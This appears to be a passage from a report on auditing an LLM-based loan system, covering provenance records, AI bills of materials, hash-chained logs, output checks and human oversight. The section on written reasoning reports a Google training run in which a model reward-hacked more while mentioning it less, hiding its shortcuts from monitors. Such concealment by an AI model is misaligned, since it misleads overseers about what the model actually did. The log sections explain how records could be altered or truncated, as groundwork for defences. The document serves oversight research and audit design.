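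Because a hash does not identify who produced a file, the producer adds a digital signature. The producer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. A supplier can still sign a false description of its training data, so the signature does not prove that the producer's statements are true.

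Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) tried to close this gap in *AIBoMGen* by having the training platform, not the developer, write and sign the record. The developer uploads the data and settings, and the platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a record that links them. In tests it reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files, with negligible extra computing time. However, developers cannot run their own code, because that code could falsify the record. The prototype supports only pre-approved classification and regression tasks, so it could not train the lender's language model. The record can prove which dataset file the platform used, but not how the contents got into that file.

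These methods also require access to the file. A lender that uses a hosted model cannot hash it, because the model runs on the provider's computers and the lender never receives the file.

### The lineage of a dataset

The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard, published in 2013, describes a history in terms of entities (things such as datasets and models), activities (events that use or produce entities) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). Suppose that the lender's application developer also trained a small model to read figures from scanned payslips. Its PROV record might contain these two steps:

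| Entities used | Activity | Agent | Entity produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned payslips bought from a vendor | Removing names | Developer's data team | Anonymised payslips, version 2 |
| Anonymised payslips, version 2; an image model from a public website | Fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) | Developer's engineers | Payslip reader, version 1.3 |

An assessor reads the table from the bottom up. Each activity has a named agent, so the assessor also knows whom to question, which helps with the problem of many hands. But the trail stops at the vendor and the public website. Nobody recorded who collected the payslips or which version of the image model the engineers downloaded.

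The policy memo *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) distinguishes a dataset's supplier from its creator and its underlying sources. The developer can easily name the supplier because it has the invoice. The underlying sources matter more for privacy and copyright, but the memo warns that downstream users may be unable to find or verify them.

The best-known audits of dataset origins come from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. In 2023 it traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence in over 70% of cases and had error rates above 50%. Its follow-up in late 2024 covered almost 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. A dataset's stated licence can therefore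 mislead a company that relies on it.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. The version for AI adds models and datasets. The two dominant formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2025) describes how a working group wrote the AI and Dataset profiles that SPDX added in April 2024. The AI profile has fields for a model's version, licence, training and limitations, and the Dataset profile has fields for origin, collection, preprocessing and sensitive content. The group considered 103 possible fields but made only five mandatory for AI and six for datasets, because it put adoption ahead of completeness. A file can therefore conform to the standard while leaving most of the history blank. The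 group also postponed fields on configuration and deployment, which the lender would need to describe its system as it runs.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its own list of about 50 "minimum elements" for AI. They include a model's version, producer, hash and lineage, and a dataset's origin, hash and licence. The author of the list should write "unknown" if the producer gives no version or if the author cannot access the model file to hash it. This rule is useful because a blank field might also mean that nobody looked.

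Friedman and Leiserson object that the G7 elements cannot serve as a minimum because they are voluntary. Their objection also matters for measurement, because a completeness percentage needs an agreed list of expected fields. Without one, two suppliers can both report 90% after counting different fields.

Filling in the fields takes work. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that at one multinational software company, automated tools could fill 40% of the fields for third-party models. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that copies what it can from a company's development records and uses a language model to draft the rest from unstructured documents. That should raise the percentage, but someone still has to check the drafted entries.

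### How complete the records are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports the largest measurement so far. It covers 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models. An OWASP tool built a bill of materials from each model's public page and scored its completeness out of 100. The mean score was 54.3, and all scores were between 46.6 and 68.7.

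| Field | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Format and serial number of the bill of materials | 100% |
| Any description | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training or other dataset named | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The mean score overstates the quality of the records, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields, such as the file's format and serial number, which the tool presumably generates itself. Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

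Some of the figures may be low because the tool missed information. It is hard to believe that none of almost 98,000 model pages mentioned an intended use, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The score therefore depends on both the developers' documentation and the tool's ability to read it. The dataset figure is probably more informative, because it varies with developers' practices. Among models whose page cited a research paper, 65% named a dataset, compared with 35% of the others.

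### Unrecorded fine-tuning

Many models on Hugging Face are modified copies of other models. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, so tests of the original may not hold for the copy. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models from a January 2025 snapshot of the site. More than half of the entries for licence and for method of modification were empty.

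Classifiers were trained to infer the missing entries from each model's tags and configuration file, which software needs to load the model. Modifying a model leaves traces in the configuration file, which often loses general settings for text generation and gains settings for a specific task. With the inferred entries, the number of chains showing how one model was made from another rose from 31,795 to 131,788, so about three-quarters of them had not been visible before. Fine-tuning had been heavily under-reported and became the most common pattern once the inferred entries were added.

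The share of licence patterns with a conflict rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. The conflict rate in the visible records was therefore roughly right, even though those records omitted more than half of the licence chains in which conflicts could occur.

Inference of this kind can help an auditor decide where to look, but it is weak evidence against a particular company. If each inferred link had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three links in a chain would be right only 73% of the time. The classifiers also don't identify the data someone used for fine-tuning, which an applicant alleging discrimination would want to know.

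### What a customer cannot see

If a provider changes a hosted model without notice, the lender's bill of materials stays the same and becomes inaccurate. The lender can run the same test applications every day and check whether the answers shift. This might show that something changed, but not what, and small changes are hard to tell from the normal variation in a language model's output. Even an accurate bill of materials lists a system's components but, as Friedman and Leiserson point out, cannot fully capture the system's state or behaviour at a particular moment.

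The lender also has little power to make the provider disclose more. The supplier agreements under Article 25 of the AI Act give rights to the provider of the high-risk system, not to the deployer. Many of the largest commercial providers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, according to Friedman and Leiserson, so records for the most widely used models are likely to have the most gaps. Friedman and Leiserson recommend listing these gaps as "known unknowns". Recording the reason for each gap would also help, because a supplier's refusal calls for a different response than a failure to ask.

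Friedman and Leiserson propose that industry, government and other interested parties agree on the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI, and that procurement rules, contracts and regulation create demand for it. They warn against relying on either measure alone. Before any agreement is reached, buyers could require suppliers to keep an internal inventory and answer questions about it, such as whether a product contains a particular dataset. Suppliers might accept this more readily than full disclosure, but buyers would depend on the suppliers' own assurances, backed by contract law or an outside certifier. Friedman and Leiserson therefore treat the internal inventory as a step towards requiring the bill of materials itself. A small lender probably could not negotiate even this step with a very large provider, so progress depends largely on governments and large buyers going first.

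### Watermarks

A watermark can help trace an output back to the system that generated it. In one common design for text, a secret key makes the model slightly favour certain words, and a detector with the key checks whether those words appear more often than chance would predict. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, include watermarking among the techniques that could support provenance records. It is most useful when the source of a text or image is unknown, whereas the lender already knows which system drafted its refusals. A watermark would not normally identify the training data. Detection is also harder in short texts, which have fewer words to check, and rewriting can remove the pattern.

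### The lender's coverage

Suppose the lender's system has 12 components. Nine have a known version and origin: the application code, software libraries, prompts, lending rules, search index, search model, file connector, output filter and credit-bureau feed. The other three, which lack one or both, are the base language model (which the lender calls by an alias), the payslip reader and the payslips used to train that reader. Coverage is 9 out of 12, or 75%.

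However, the base model drafts every recommendation, so none of the 10,000 recommendations a month has a complete provenance. Suppose also that 6,000 applications include scanned payslips and the other 4,000 do not need the payslip reader. The two measures then respond very differently to repairs:

| Gaps closed | Component coverage | Recommendations with complete provenance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 12 (75%) | 0% |
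| Payslip reader and its training data | 11 of 12 (92%) | 0% |
| Base model only | 10 of 12 (83%) | 40% |

A manager judged on component coverage would fix the payslip reader, which is easier because the developer controls it. The figure is also easy to inflate. If the lender listed 200 software libraries separately instead of as one component, coverage would rise from 75% to almost 99% without anyone learning anything new. Counting recommendations instead of components avoids this, because splitting up a known component does not change the result.

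Neither percentage shows whether anyone can use the record. An assessor could test that with a drill, announcing that a certain dataset is contaminated and timing how long the lender takes to list the affected systems. Such contamination does happen, as when Stanford researchers found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a large public image dataset. For the payslip data, the lender could trace the problem to the payslip reader and the 6,000 applications a month that use it, but for a dataset that the base model's provider might have used, the lender would have to ask the provider, which might refuse to answer.

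## Logs: reconstructing what the application did

The lender can use provenance records to find out which model was in use on 10 March. To explain a refusal from that day, the lender also needs to know what information the model received, what it wrote, and what software and staff then did with the draft. The application's log can hold all of this if the developer designed it to.

In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll defines traceability as showing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, and connecting the technical records to the goals of governance. This takes more than a record of events. Suppose the log shows that the application counted an applicant's five months in her current job against her, because the lending rules require six. A supervisor would want to know who chose six months, on what evidence and to achieve what. The supervisor can find this out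 if the log entry gives the version of the rule, and the rule's history records which committee approved it and why. Without these records, the lender could not justify the six-month requirement, even if it could prove that it applied the rule exactly.

In his 2020 chapter, Kroll explains that engineers usually set a rule in advance, such as the weight a bridge must bear, and verify that the product follows it. This works poorly when people disagree about the rule, when the rule needs interpretation, or when a model has learned it from data and nobody has written it down. Someone then has to judge the system's behaviour afterwards, which requires records of what it did.

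Singh, Cobbe and Norval call their approach "decision provenance", and according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) it covers both the inputs to a decision and its later effects across connected components. For example, if the lender also sent its refusal to a loan broker, it would need to know it had done so to correct a mistake there.

### What an output record contains

An output record is the stored data about one output. The fields below draw on the designs in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) and *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026), with a few additions for the lender's case.

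| Field | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| Case number and event number | Which events belong to this application |
| Time of each event | What happened first |
| Versions of the model, prompt and lending rules | What produced the draft |
| Generation settings | How much random variation the developer allowed |
| Input, or a pointer to it | What the applicant submitted |
| Retrieved documents, with versions | What the model had in front of it |
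| The draft exactly as generated | What the model wrote before anyone edited it |
| Each automatic check and its result | Which filters ran, and on what evidence |
| Human actions | Who opened, changed and signed the draft |
| Link to approvals | Who allowed this version into service |

Developers can't assume that their tools fill in these fields. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software and running AI models. None of them recorded by default a hash covering everything that shapes a system's behaviour (the model version, instructions, tools, retrieval and settings). Of the 27 platforms for serving models and agents, 16 kept fixed version numbers, but behind aliases. Azarang also describes a system that passed its release checks based on 14 evidence records. The checks did not detect that the identity field was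 empty in all 14. Because the survey covered only documentation, some platforms may record more than it found.

### One recommendation, from input to record

SAFESHIELD divides the work around a language model into four decisions: whether to admit a request, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence for an answer, and whether to release the answer. Zhou and colleagues built it for small language models that run on an organisation's own machines, but the same division suits the lender. In this invented case, the log for one application on 10 March has six entries.

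| Entry | Time | Event | What the log stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | The input check admits the application | The check's version and result |
| 2 | 09:14:03 | The application selects the rules for personal loans | Rule set, version 7 |
| 3 | 09:14:04 | It retrieves two payslips and a credit report | Document numbers, dates and hashes |
| 4 | 09:14:09 | The model drafts a refusal | Model version, prompt version, settings, full text |
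| 5 | 09:14:11 | The output check flags the draft | The unsupported claim, the score and the threshold |
| 6 | 11:09:40 | A senior loan officer edits the draft and confirms the refusal | Name, time of opening, changes, decision |

The draft makes four factual claims about the applicant: she earns €2,100 a month after tax, repays €640 a month on other debts, has been in her job for five months and missed a card payment in November. The output check finds the first three in the retrieved documents. The credit report does not mention a missed payment, so the application sends the draft to a senior officer instead of following the normal route. The officer deletes the claim but confirms the refusal because the rules require six months in the job.

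When the applicant complains in September, the lender can show that the model generated a false claim of a missed payment, that an officer removed it and that the refusal was based on the employment rule. If the lender had kept only the final letter, nobody could tell whether the false claim had affected the decision.

Zhou and colleagues log passes, such as entries 1 and 2, as well as flags and blocks, because letting a request continue is also a decision. A developer short of storage might drop the passes, but an investigator would need them if a harmful output got through.

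The record should also show what evidence each check received. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the final check normally had access to the documents the system had retrieved, and it made the right decision in 96.0% of cases. When the researchers withheld the documents without changing the check, accuracy fell to 69.5%. A log entry that reads only "output check: passed" would look the same in both conditions.

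### How a log can reveal tampering

The lender controls its own log, so a sceptical supervisor might wonder whether someone edited it after the complaint. A hash chain makes editing easier to detect. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, which in shortened form might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Draft recommends refusal | 3d90 | a41f |
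| 5 | Support score 0.75, flagged | a41f | 7c02 |
| 6 | Officer confirms refusal | 7c02 | e95b |

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, computes each log entry's hash from the previous entry's hash, the entry's sequence number and its content. To verify the log, a program recomputes every hash from the first entry onward and reports the first one that does not match.

Suppose an employee changes the score in entry 5 from 0.75 to 0.90. The content no longer produces the hash 7c02, so verification fails at entry 5. If the employee also replaces that hash with the correct new one, verification fails at entry 6, which still contains 7c02. To hide the change, the employee has to recompute every later entry.

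Someone with full control of the log can do that, and it would take a computer very little time. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic engineering, sets out this weakness and another that is easier to overlook. The beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a log still passes verification after someone deletes its last 50 entries.

One defence is to compute the hashes with a secret key and keep the key away from anyone who can write to the log. Another is to deposit the latest hash and the number of entries with an outside party. If the lender sent both to its auditor every evening, the auditor could detect whether the lender had later rewritten or shortened the log up to that point. Entries made since the last deposit would remain unprotected.

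*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of a log with a secret key. The test altered ten-entry logs in five ways, including changing a field, removing a middle entry and swapping two entries, with 100 trials of each. Verification detected all 500 alterations. This suggests that the software works as intended, but the result was almost certain because the simulated attackers did not have the key and none of the five methods removed entries from the end of the log.

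Even an intact chain shows only that the entries have not changed since the software wrote them. If the application records the wrong model version, the chain preserves the mistake. A chain also does not show that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging design, lists completeness as a "non-goal" because the recorder cannot capture events that never reach it.

Log entries can go missing by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 9.66% of records disappeared when two programs wrote to a log at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did, with no warning from the software. At the lower rate, the lender would lose the records of 966 of its 10,000 monthly recommendations. The simplest check is to compare the log with another source, such as the loan system's own count of decisions.

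### Audit trails for the whole life of a system

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian use a hash chain to connect the technical log with managers' decisions, which brings their design close to Kroll's idea of traceability. The first of the design's three layers captures events from training, testing, deployment and use, along with three kinds of human decision: approvals, waivers of a normal control, and formal statements about matters such as licensing. The record of each decision includes the person responsible, the reason, the versions it covers and any conditions. The second layer stores everything in one chained log. The third lets an auditor verify the chain and retrieve, for example, every event that affected one model between two dates.

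The paper's main example is an imagined bank whose chatbot answers mortgage questions. A customer follows its advice, and months later the bank's underwriters tell him that the product is unsuitable for his income. If its records were scattered, the bank would have to search emails and configuration files to learn which version of the chatbot he had used. With the audit trail, investigators could look up the model, prompt and settings in force that day, who had approved the launch and whether the approval covered customers like him. They would still have to read other logs and interview staff to find out why the chatbot gave that advice. As Ojewale and colleagues note, a sequence of events does not prove that one caused another.

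Putting approvals and technical events in the same log also makes some rules easy to test. One proposed rule is that an approval must come before any deployment. An assessor could test this by counting deployments. If 18 of the lender's 20 changes to prompts and models in a year had prior approval, the rate would be 90%, and the two exceptions would be worth asking about. The rate would not measure whether approvers had considered the changes before approving them.

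The design also partly addresses the problem of many hands. A model provider that won't share its logs could publish a signed reference to an entry, with a few harmless details such as the version and a hash. The lender could later ask a court or supervisor to obtain the full entry, and the provider could not substitute a different one undetected.

Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source Python library to show that the design is practical. It records training runs, datasets and requests to a model, and has a command for entering approvals and a program that verifies the chain. They describe the overhead as modest but publish no measurements. They also did not test how many real decisions, if any, auditors could rebuild from the log. By default the library stores little of what users write, so an organisation that relied on it alone might know that a request was made but be unable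 to read it.

### Sources and abstentions

An assessor can use a log to measure how the application behaves. The easiest measure is the share of outputs that cite a source. If 9,800 of the lender's 10,000 drafts cite at least one document, the share is 98%. The draft with the invented missed payment would count as a success because it cited a credit report.

The abstention rate is the share of cases in which the application declines to make a recommendation. The rate is almost impossible to interpret alone, since a high rate could reflect caution or a broken search index. It becomes useful once someone has established which cases the application should have declined. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 files lack a document that the rules require. The application abstains on 300 files, and 240 of those are among the 400. It has declined 60% of the files it should have declined, and 80% of its abstentions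 were justified. The other 160 incomplete files received a recommendation, and an assessor would probably want to check those first.

### The support threshold

A support score measures how much of the model's output the documents support. In a worked example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, the documents support three of an output's four claims, so the score is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. This is below the organisation's threshold of 0.85, so the software flags the output and sends it to review. The software did the same with the lender's draft in entry 5.

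A threshold of 0.85 is stricter for short drafts than for long ones. A draft with six or fewer claims passes only if every claim is supported, because even with six claims, one unsupported claim lowers the score to about 0.83 (5 ÷ 6). A draft with seven claims can contain one unsupported claim and still pass, because 6 ÷ 7 is about 0.86. A model could therefore raise its score by adding trivial facts such as the applicant's postcode. The lender could avoid this by flagging any draft in which a claim that matters to the decision lacks support, though someone would have to define which claims matter.

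A bad recommendation can also come with a score of 1. The credit report may be wrong, the model may have left out a fact in the applicant's favour, or it may have misapplied the lending rules even though the facts were right.

When no documents are available for comparison, the software can ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe ten answers that fall into groups of seven, two and one according to their meaning. They measure the spread by entropy, which is 0 when all the answers agree and about 1.10 when they are split equally among three groups. Here it is about 0.80, which suggests that the model's answer is uncertain. The lender can use this method without access to the model's internals, but it misses errors that the model makes consistently. Ten answers that all wrongly described a payment as missed would have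 an entropy of 0.

### Who chooses the threshold

No threshold is correct for every system. Chaturvedi and colleagues recommend setting it with a sample of outputs that people have already judged, weighing false alarms against missed errors. Suppose that the lender tests three thresholds on 1,000 past drafts, of which 50 were wrong:

| Threshold | Drafts flagged | Wrong drafts flagged | Wrong drafts missed |
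|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.85 | 150 | 35 | 15 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 42 | 8 |

If the live system behaves the same way, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 would flag 70 more wrong drafts a month. It would also send 1,500 more drafts to senior officers, adding 250 hours of review at ten minutes each. A software engineer can produce this table, but whether catching errors for 70 applicants justifies 250 hours of review is a question of lending policy. Somebody accountable for that policy, such as the lender's head of credit risk, should decide.

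For this reason, Chaturvedi and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as an accountability decision and want organisations to record the justification. A useful entry would give the threshold, the date, the name of the person who approved it, the test results and the reason for accepting the remaining errors. A supervisor could then ask why the lender accepted missing 15 wrong drafts in every 1,000. The entry would also expose a less obvious failure, in which a manager lowers the threshold to 0.70 to clear a backlog and nobody raises it again.

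### The reconstruction rate

The most direct way to test a log is to try to reconstruct from it how decisions were made. The reconstruction rate is the share of sampled decisions for which an assessor succeeds. To measure it, the lender could draw 80 decisions at random from a past month and give the case numbers to an assessor who did not build the system. For each decision, the assessor tries to establish the input, the versions in use, the documents retrieved, the draft, the checks and the human decision. The lender should write down in advance what counts as success.

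If the assessor can rebuild 60 of the 80, the rate is 75%. Because this is a sample, the rate for the whole month may differ. Wilson's method, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 65% to 83%. If the lender rebuilt 64 of 80 the following year, the rate would rise to 80%, but the increase might easily be due to chance. A sample of 320 with the same 75% result would narrow the interval to about 70% to 79%.

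The failures are often more useful than the rate. These are the 20 decisions that the assessor could not rebuild, sorted by the main gap:

| What was missing | Decisions |
|---|---|
| The retrieved documents | 9 |
| The version of the prompt or lending rules | 6 |
| The loan officer's changes to the draft | 3 |
| The whole record | 2 |

Storing the retrieved documents would raise the rate in this sample to 69 out of 80, or 86%.

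Several choices can distort the result. The sample has to come from the loan system's list of decisions, because a sample drawn from the log would exclude any decision missing from it. The age of the decisions also matters. The lender might rebuild nearly everything from last month but very little from seven months ago, because the law may already have allowed it to delete those logs. The definition of success matters most. The example assumes that the lender has stopped calling its base model by an alias. If it had not, a strict assessor would have to put the rate at 0%, since nobody could tell which model wrote any of the drafts.

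The rate also doesn't measure whether the decisions were right. A lender could reconstruct all 500 wrong recommendations it makes in a month and correct none of them.

### Different outputs from the same input

The lender has to store the draft itself, because running the model again may not reproduce it. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same file can produce a refusal at 09:14 and an approval at 09:15. Fixing the settings that control this randomness helps, but small differences in how the computers carry out the calculations can still change the text.

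Repeated runs are still informative. If the lender reruns the March file ten times on the same version and gets seven refusals and three approvals, the original refusal may well be genuine. But the applicant has learned that her result depended partly on chance, which seems a fair ground for complaint.

### Privacy

The record that best explains a loan decision contains private information, such as payslips, debts and perhaps a medical reason for a gap in employment. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping hashes and edited summaries in the main log and the full text in a separate store with tighter access. If every copy of a payslip is deleted, it cannot be recovered from its hash. Hashing also gives weak protection to short, predictable data, because anyone can hash every possible date of birth and see which one matches.

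*aiAuthZ* lets an operator delete personal data from a hash chain in which every entry must stay in place. It calculates each entry's hash from a hash of the personal data instead of from the data itself, so the chain still verifies after the operator erases the encrypted data at the end of the retention period. An auditor can then still prove that the lender refused someone on 10 March but can no longer reconstruct the reasons, so every erasure lowers the reconstruction rate for old decisions.

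Staff have privacy interests too. Entry 6 shows how long the senior officer had the file open, and a manager could use thousands of such entries to rank officers by speed. Officers who know someone is timing them may also work differently. Ojewale and colleagues argue that organisations should restrict access to logs and record who looks at them.

### Agents that act before anyone reads the log

An AI agent uses software tools to take a series of actions, such as sending emails or changing records. If the lender let an agent send refusal letters, the log might show an error within a second, but the applicant would have the letter before any employee read the entry. In such cases, logging alone only helps people find out what went wrong.

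*aiAuthZ* therefore has a separate service decide whether the agent may use a tool and record the decision in the chained log. The agent's own computer holds neither the rules nor the keys, which makes it harder for a faulty or hijacked agent to grant itself permission or alter the records.

An agent's log also needs fields that the lender's current system can do without. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports a list from compliance guidance:

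- the agent's identity
- the person who authorised it
- the data it read, and how sensitive they were
- the operation it performed
- the result of the check against policy
- a tamper-evident time

The same guidance stresses recording each event when it happens. An agent that writes a summary at the end of a task can leave out a step, and if it crashes halfway there may be no summary at all. A draft internet standard covers hash-chained agent logs, but according to *Agent Flight Recorder* it includes no evaluation.

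### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the lender could store this text with every draft. The text is another output of the model and can omit what the model did, so an investigator can't assume that it explains the decision.

Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. If the training also puts pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still using them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which covers Google's approach to safety for the model, describes a small training run in which Google looked for this effect.

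Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who had only the written reasoning would have concluded that hacking was declining. In a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant after Google hid the reasoning, which removed the direct pressure on it. This suggests that the pressure had made the model mention hacking less often.

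This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the lender cannot assume that its own model's reasoning leaves out a third of its shortcuts. But even at the start of training, about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned. A shortcut mentioned in the reasoning is useful evidence, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the model didn't take one.

Some models may also do more of their work without leaving a text record. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) cites a September 2026 TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that operates outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

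Researchers at Anthropic who investigate misbehaviour by AI models read a model's written reasoning with caution and compare it with what the model does in similar runs. The lender could do the same on a small scale. Suppose the model wrote that it recommended refusal because the applicant had been in her job for only five months. The lender could run the file 50 times unchanged and 50 times with "five months" changed to "five years". If the model recommended refusal about equally often both ways, the length of employment probably had little influence on the recommendation, and the lender would need to look for another reason.

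## Human oversight: who reviews what, and with what power

The last entry in the lender's log for 10 March names a senior loan officer who edited a draft and confirmed the refusal. The entry proves that a person was involved, but it does not show whether she could have approved the loan on her own authority or how many other drafts were waiting for her.

People usually call such involvement "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote a typical definition that asks only for human input "at some level", and find it too vague to mean much. They want a description of any such system to cover who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. For the lender, the answers might look like this:

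| Question | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Five loan officers, including the senior ones |
| Which outputs? | All 10,000 drafts a month |
| When? | Before the applicant hears anything |
| On what evidence? | The draft, the applicant's documents and the lending rules |
| With what authority? | Any officer can reject a draft without asking a manager |
| With how much time? | 120 hours a month each |

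An assessor can check each answer, but also needs to know what the review is for. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) want regulators to choose among the possible roles before they put a person into a system. The nine roles they list include correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons for a decision and protecting the dignity of the person affected. An officer whose job is to explain refusals could do it well and still miss every wrong draft, so counting the errors she catches would be the wrong test of her work.

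### The main arrangements

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual labels: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" steps in for exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. These labels are often less informative than what the system does if the person does nothing. Some systems wait for an instruction, and others continue until somebody stops them.

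**Review of every output.** The officer sees one draft and one file, and no letter goes out until she signs. She may sign without reading. Even if she reads carefully, she can go wrong, because a draft that recommends refusal draws her attention to whatever supports refusal. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, suggest showing reviewers the system's output only after they have reached their own view. That takes longer and removes much of the reason for having a draft.

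**Supervision of overall behaviour.** Here the reviewer sees totals and trends, and the system keeps running unless she intervenes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring system that transcribes video interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts worse, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager looking at one applicant might notice bad audio, but only a technician comparing groups over time would see that the system gives lower scores to non-native speakers. By the time she sees the pattern, it has affected many people, and she may not be able to tell which of them deserved an interview.

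**Escalation on a trigger.** The lender's output check already uses a trigger when it sends a draft with an unsupported claim to a senior officer. Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal version, called conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. If the set contains only "approve", the system approves the application automatically. If it contains both "approve" and "refuse", a person chooses. The reviewer sees only cases flagged as uncertain, so she never sees the mistakes among the automatic decisions. The minimum probability also holds only on average, and only while new applications resemble the ones used to calibrate the system.

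**Approval before an agent acts.** Suppose the lender lets an AI agent request documents, update records and send letters. The agent proposes an action, such as sending a refusal letter, and waits for the officer to approve or reject it. She may not see the twenty earlier steps that led to the proposal, one of which might have attached the wrong credit report. If the agent asks her to approve every step, she will probably start doing so by habit.

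*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes that an AI agent's authority should depend on the risk of each action. A lender's agent might open files freely, request missing payslips under supervision, and never send a refusal without approval. The paper adds that a person's correction must take effect, so if a loan officer edits a letter, the software must send the edited version. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that older oversight arrangements assume a person receives an output and then decides what to do. However, an agent's output may be an action it has already taken. Gaube and colleagues think real-time review may be infeasible when several agents interact, so developers might need to build in limits on the agents' actions before deployment.

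### Why time limits the choice

Five officers with 120 hours each have 600 hours a month, or 3.6 minutes for each of 10,000 applications. In that time an officer has to read the draft, the payslips and the credit report, and compare them with the lending rules. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the lender needs about 1,667 hours a month, or 14 officers. Its five officers could properly review 3,600 applications a month.

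The lender could instead review fewer files and spend longer on each. The table compares some options, using the 500 wrong drafts a month and the earlier test of the output check. In that test, the check flagged 15% of all drafts and 70% of the wrong ones at a threshold of 0.85.

| Files selected | Number reviewed | Minutes per file | Wrong drafts reviewed | Wrong drafts nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
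| All | 10,000 | 3.6 | 500 | 0 |
| Random 10% | 1,000 | 36 | About 50 | About 450 |
| Flagged by the output check | 1,500 | 24 | 350 | 150 |
| Flagged, plus 300 random others | 1,800 | 20 | About 355 | About 145 |

Random sampling protects applicants poorly, since nine out of ten wrong drafts are sent without review, but it does measure the error rate. If the officers find 50 wrong drafts in a sample of 1,000, the rate for the whole month is probably between 3.8% and 6.5%, provided they recognise every wrong draft they read.

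Selection by risk puts far more wrong drafts in front of the officers, but the lender can't use it to find out what the check misses. A draft that gets every fact right but misapplies a lending rule would pass the check every time. By reviewing the 300 random files in the last row, the officers would catch only about five more wrong drafts, but the lender would learn from those five that the check misses a type of error. Other selection rules miss errors too. If the officers reviewed only refusals, nobody would notice loans to people who cannot afford them.

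Both methods also leave thousands of applicants with a decision that no person has looked at. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, with some exceptions, so a lender that stops reviewing every file may bring most of its decisions under that restriction. The lender therefore has a legal reason to keep a 3.6-minute review even if it catches almost nothing.

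### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. To apply them, suppose the lender keeps the credit report in a separate program, ranks its officers by how many files they close, and requires a 15-minute written report for each rejected draft.

| Condition | What it requires | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the outcome | Present, if the software sends the letter she approved |
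| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the case, the risk and her options | Weak, because checking the credit report uses up much of the 3.6 minutes |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out, which takes sustained attention | Doubtful by the hundredth file of the day |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Under strain, because each rejection costs her the time for four other files |

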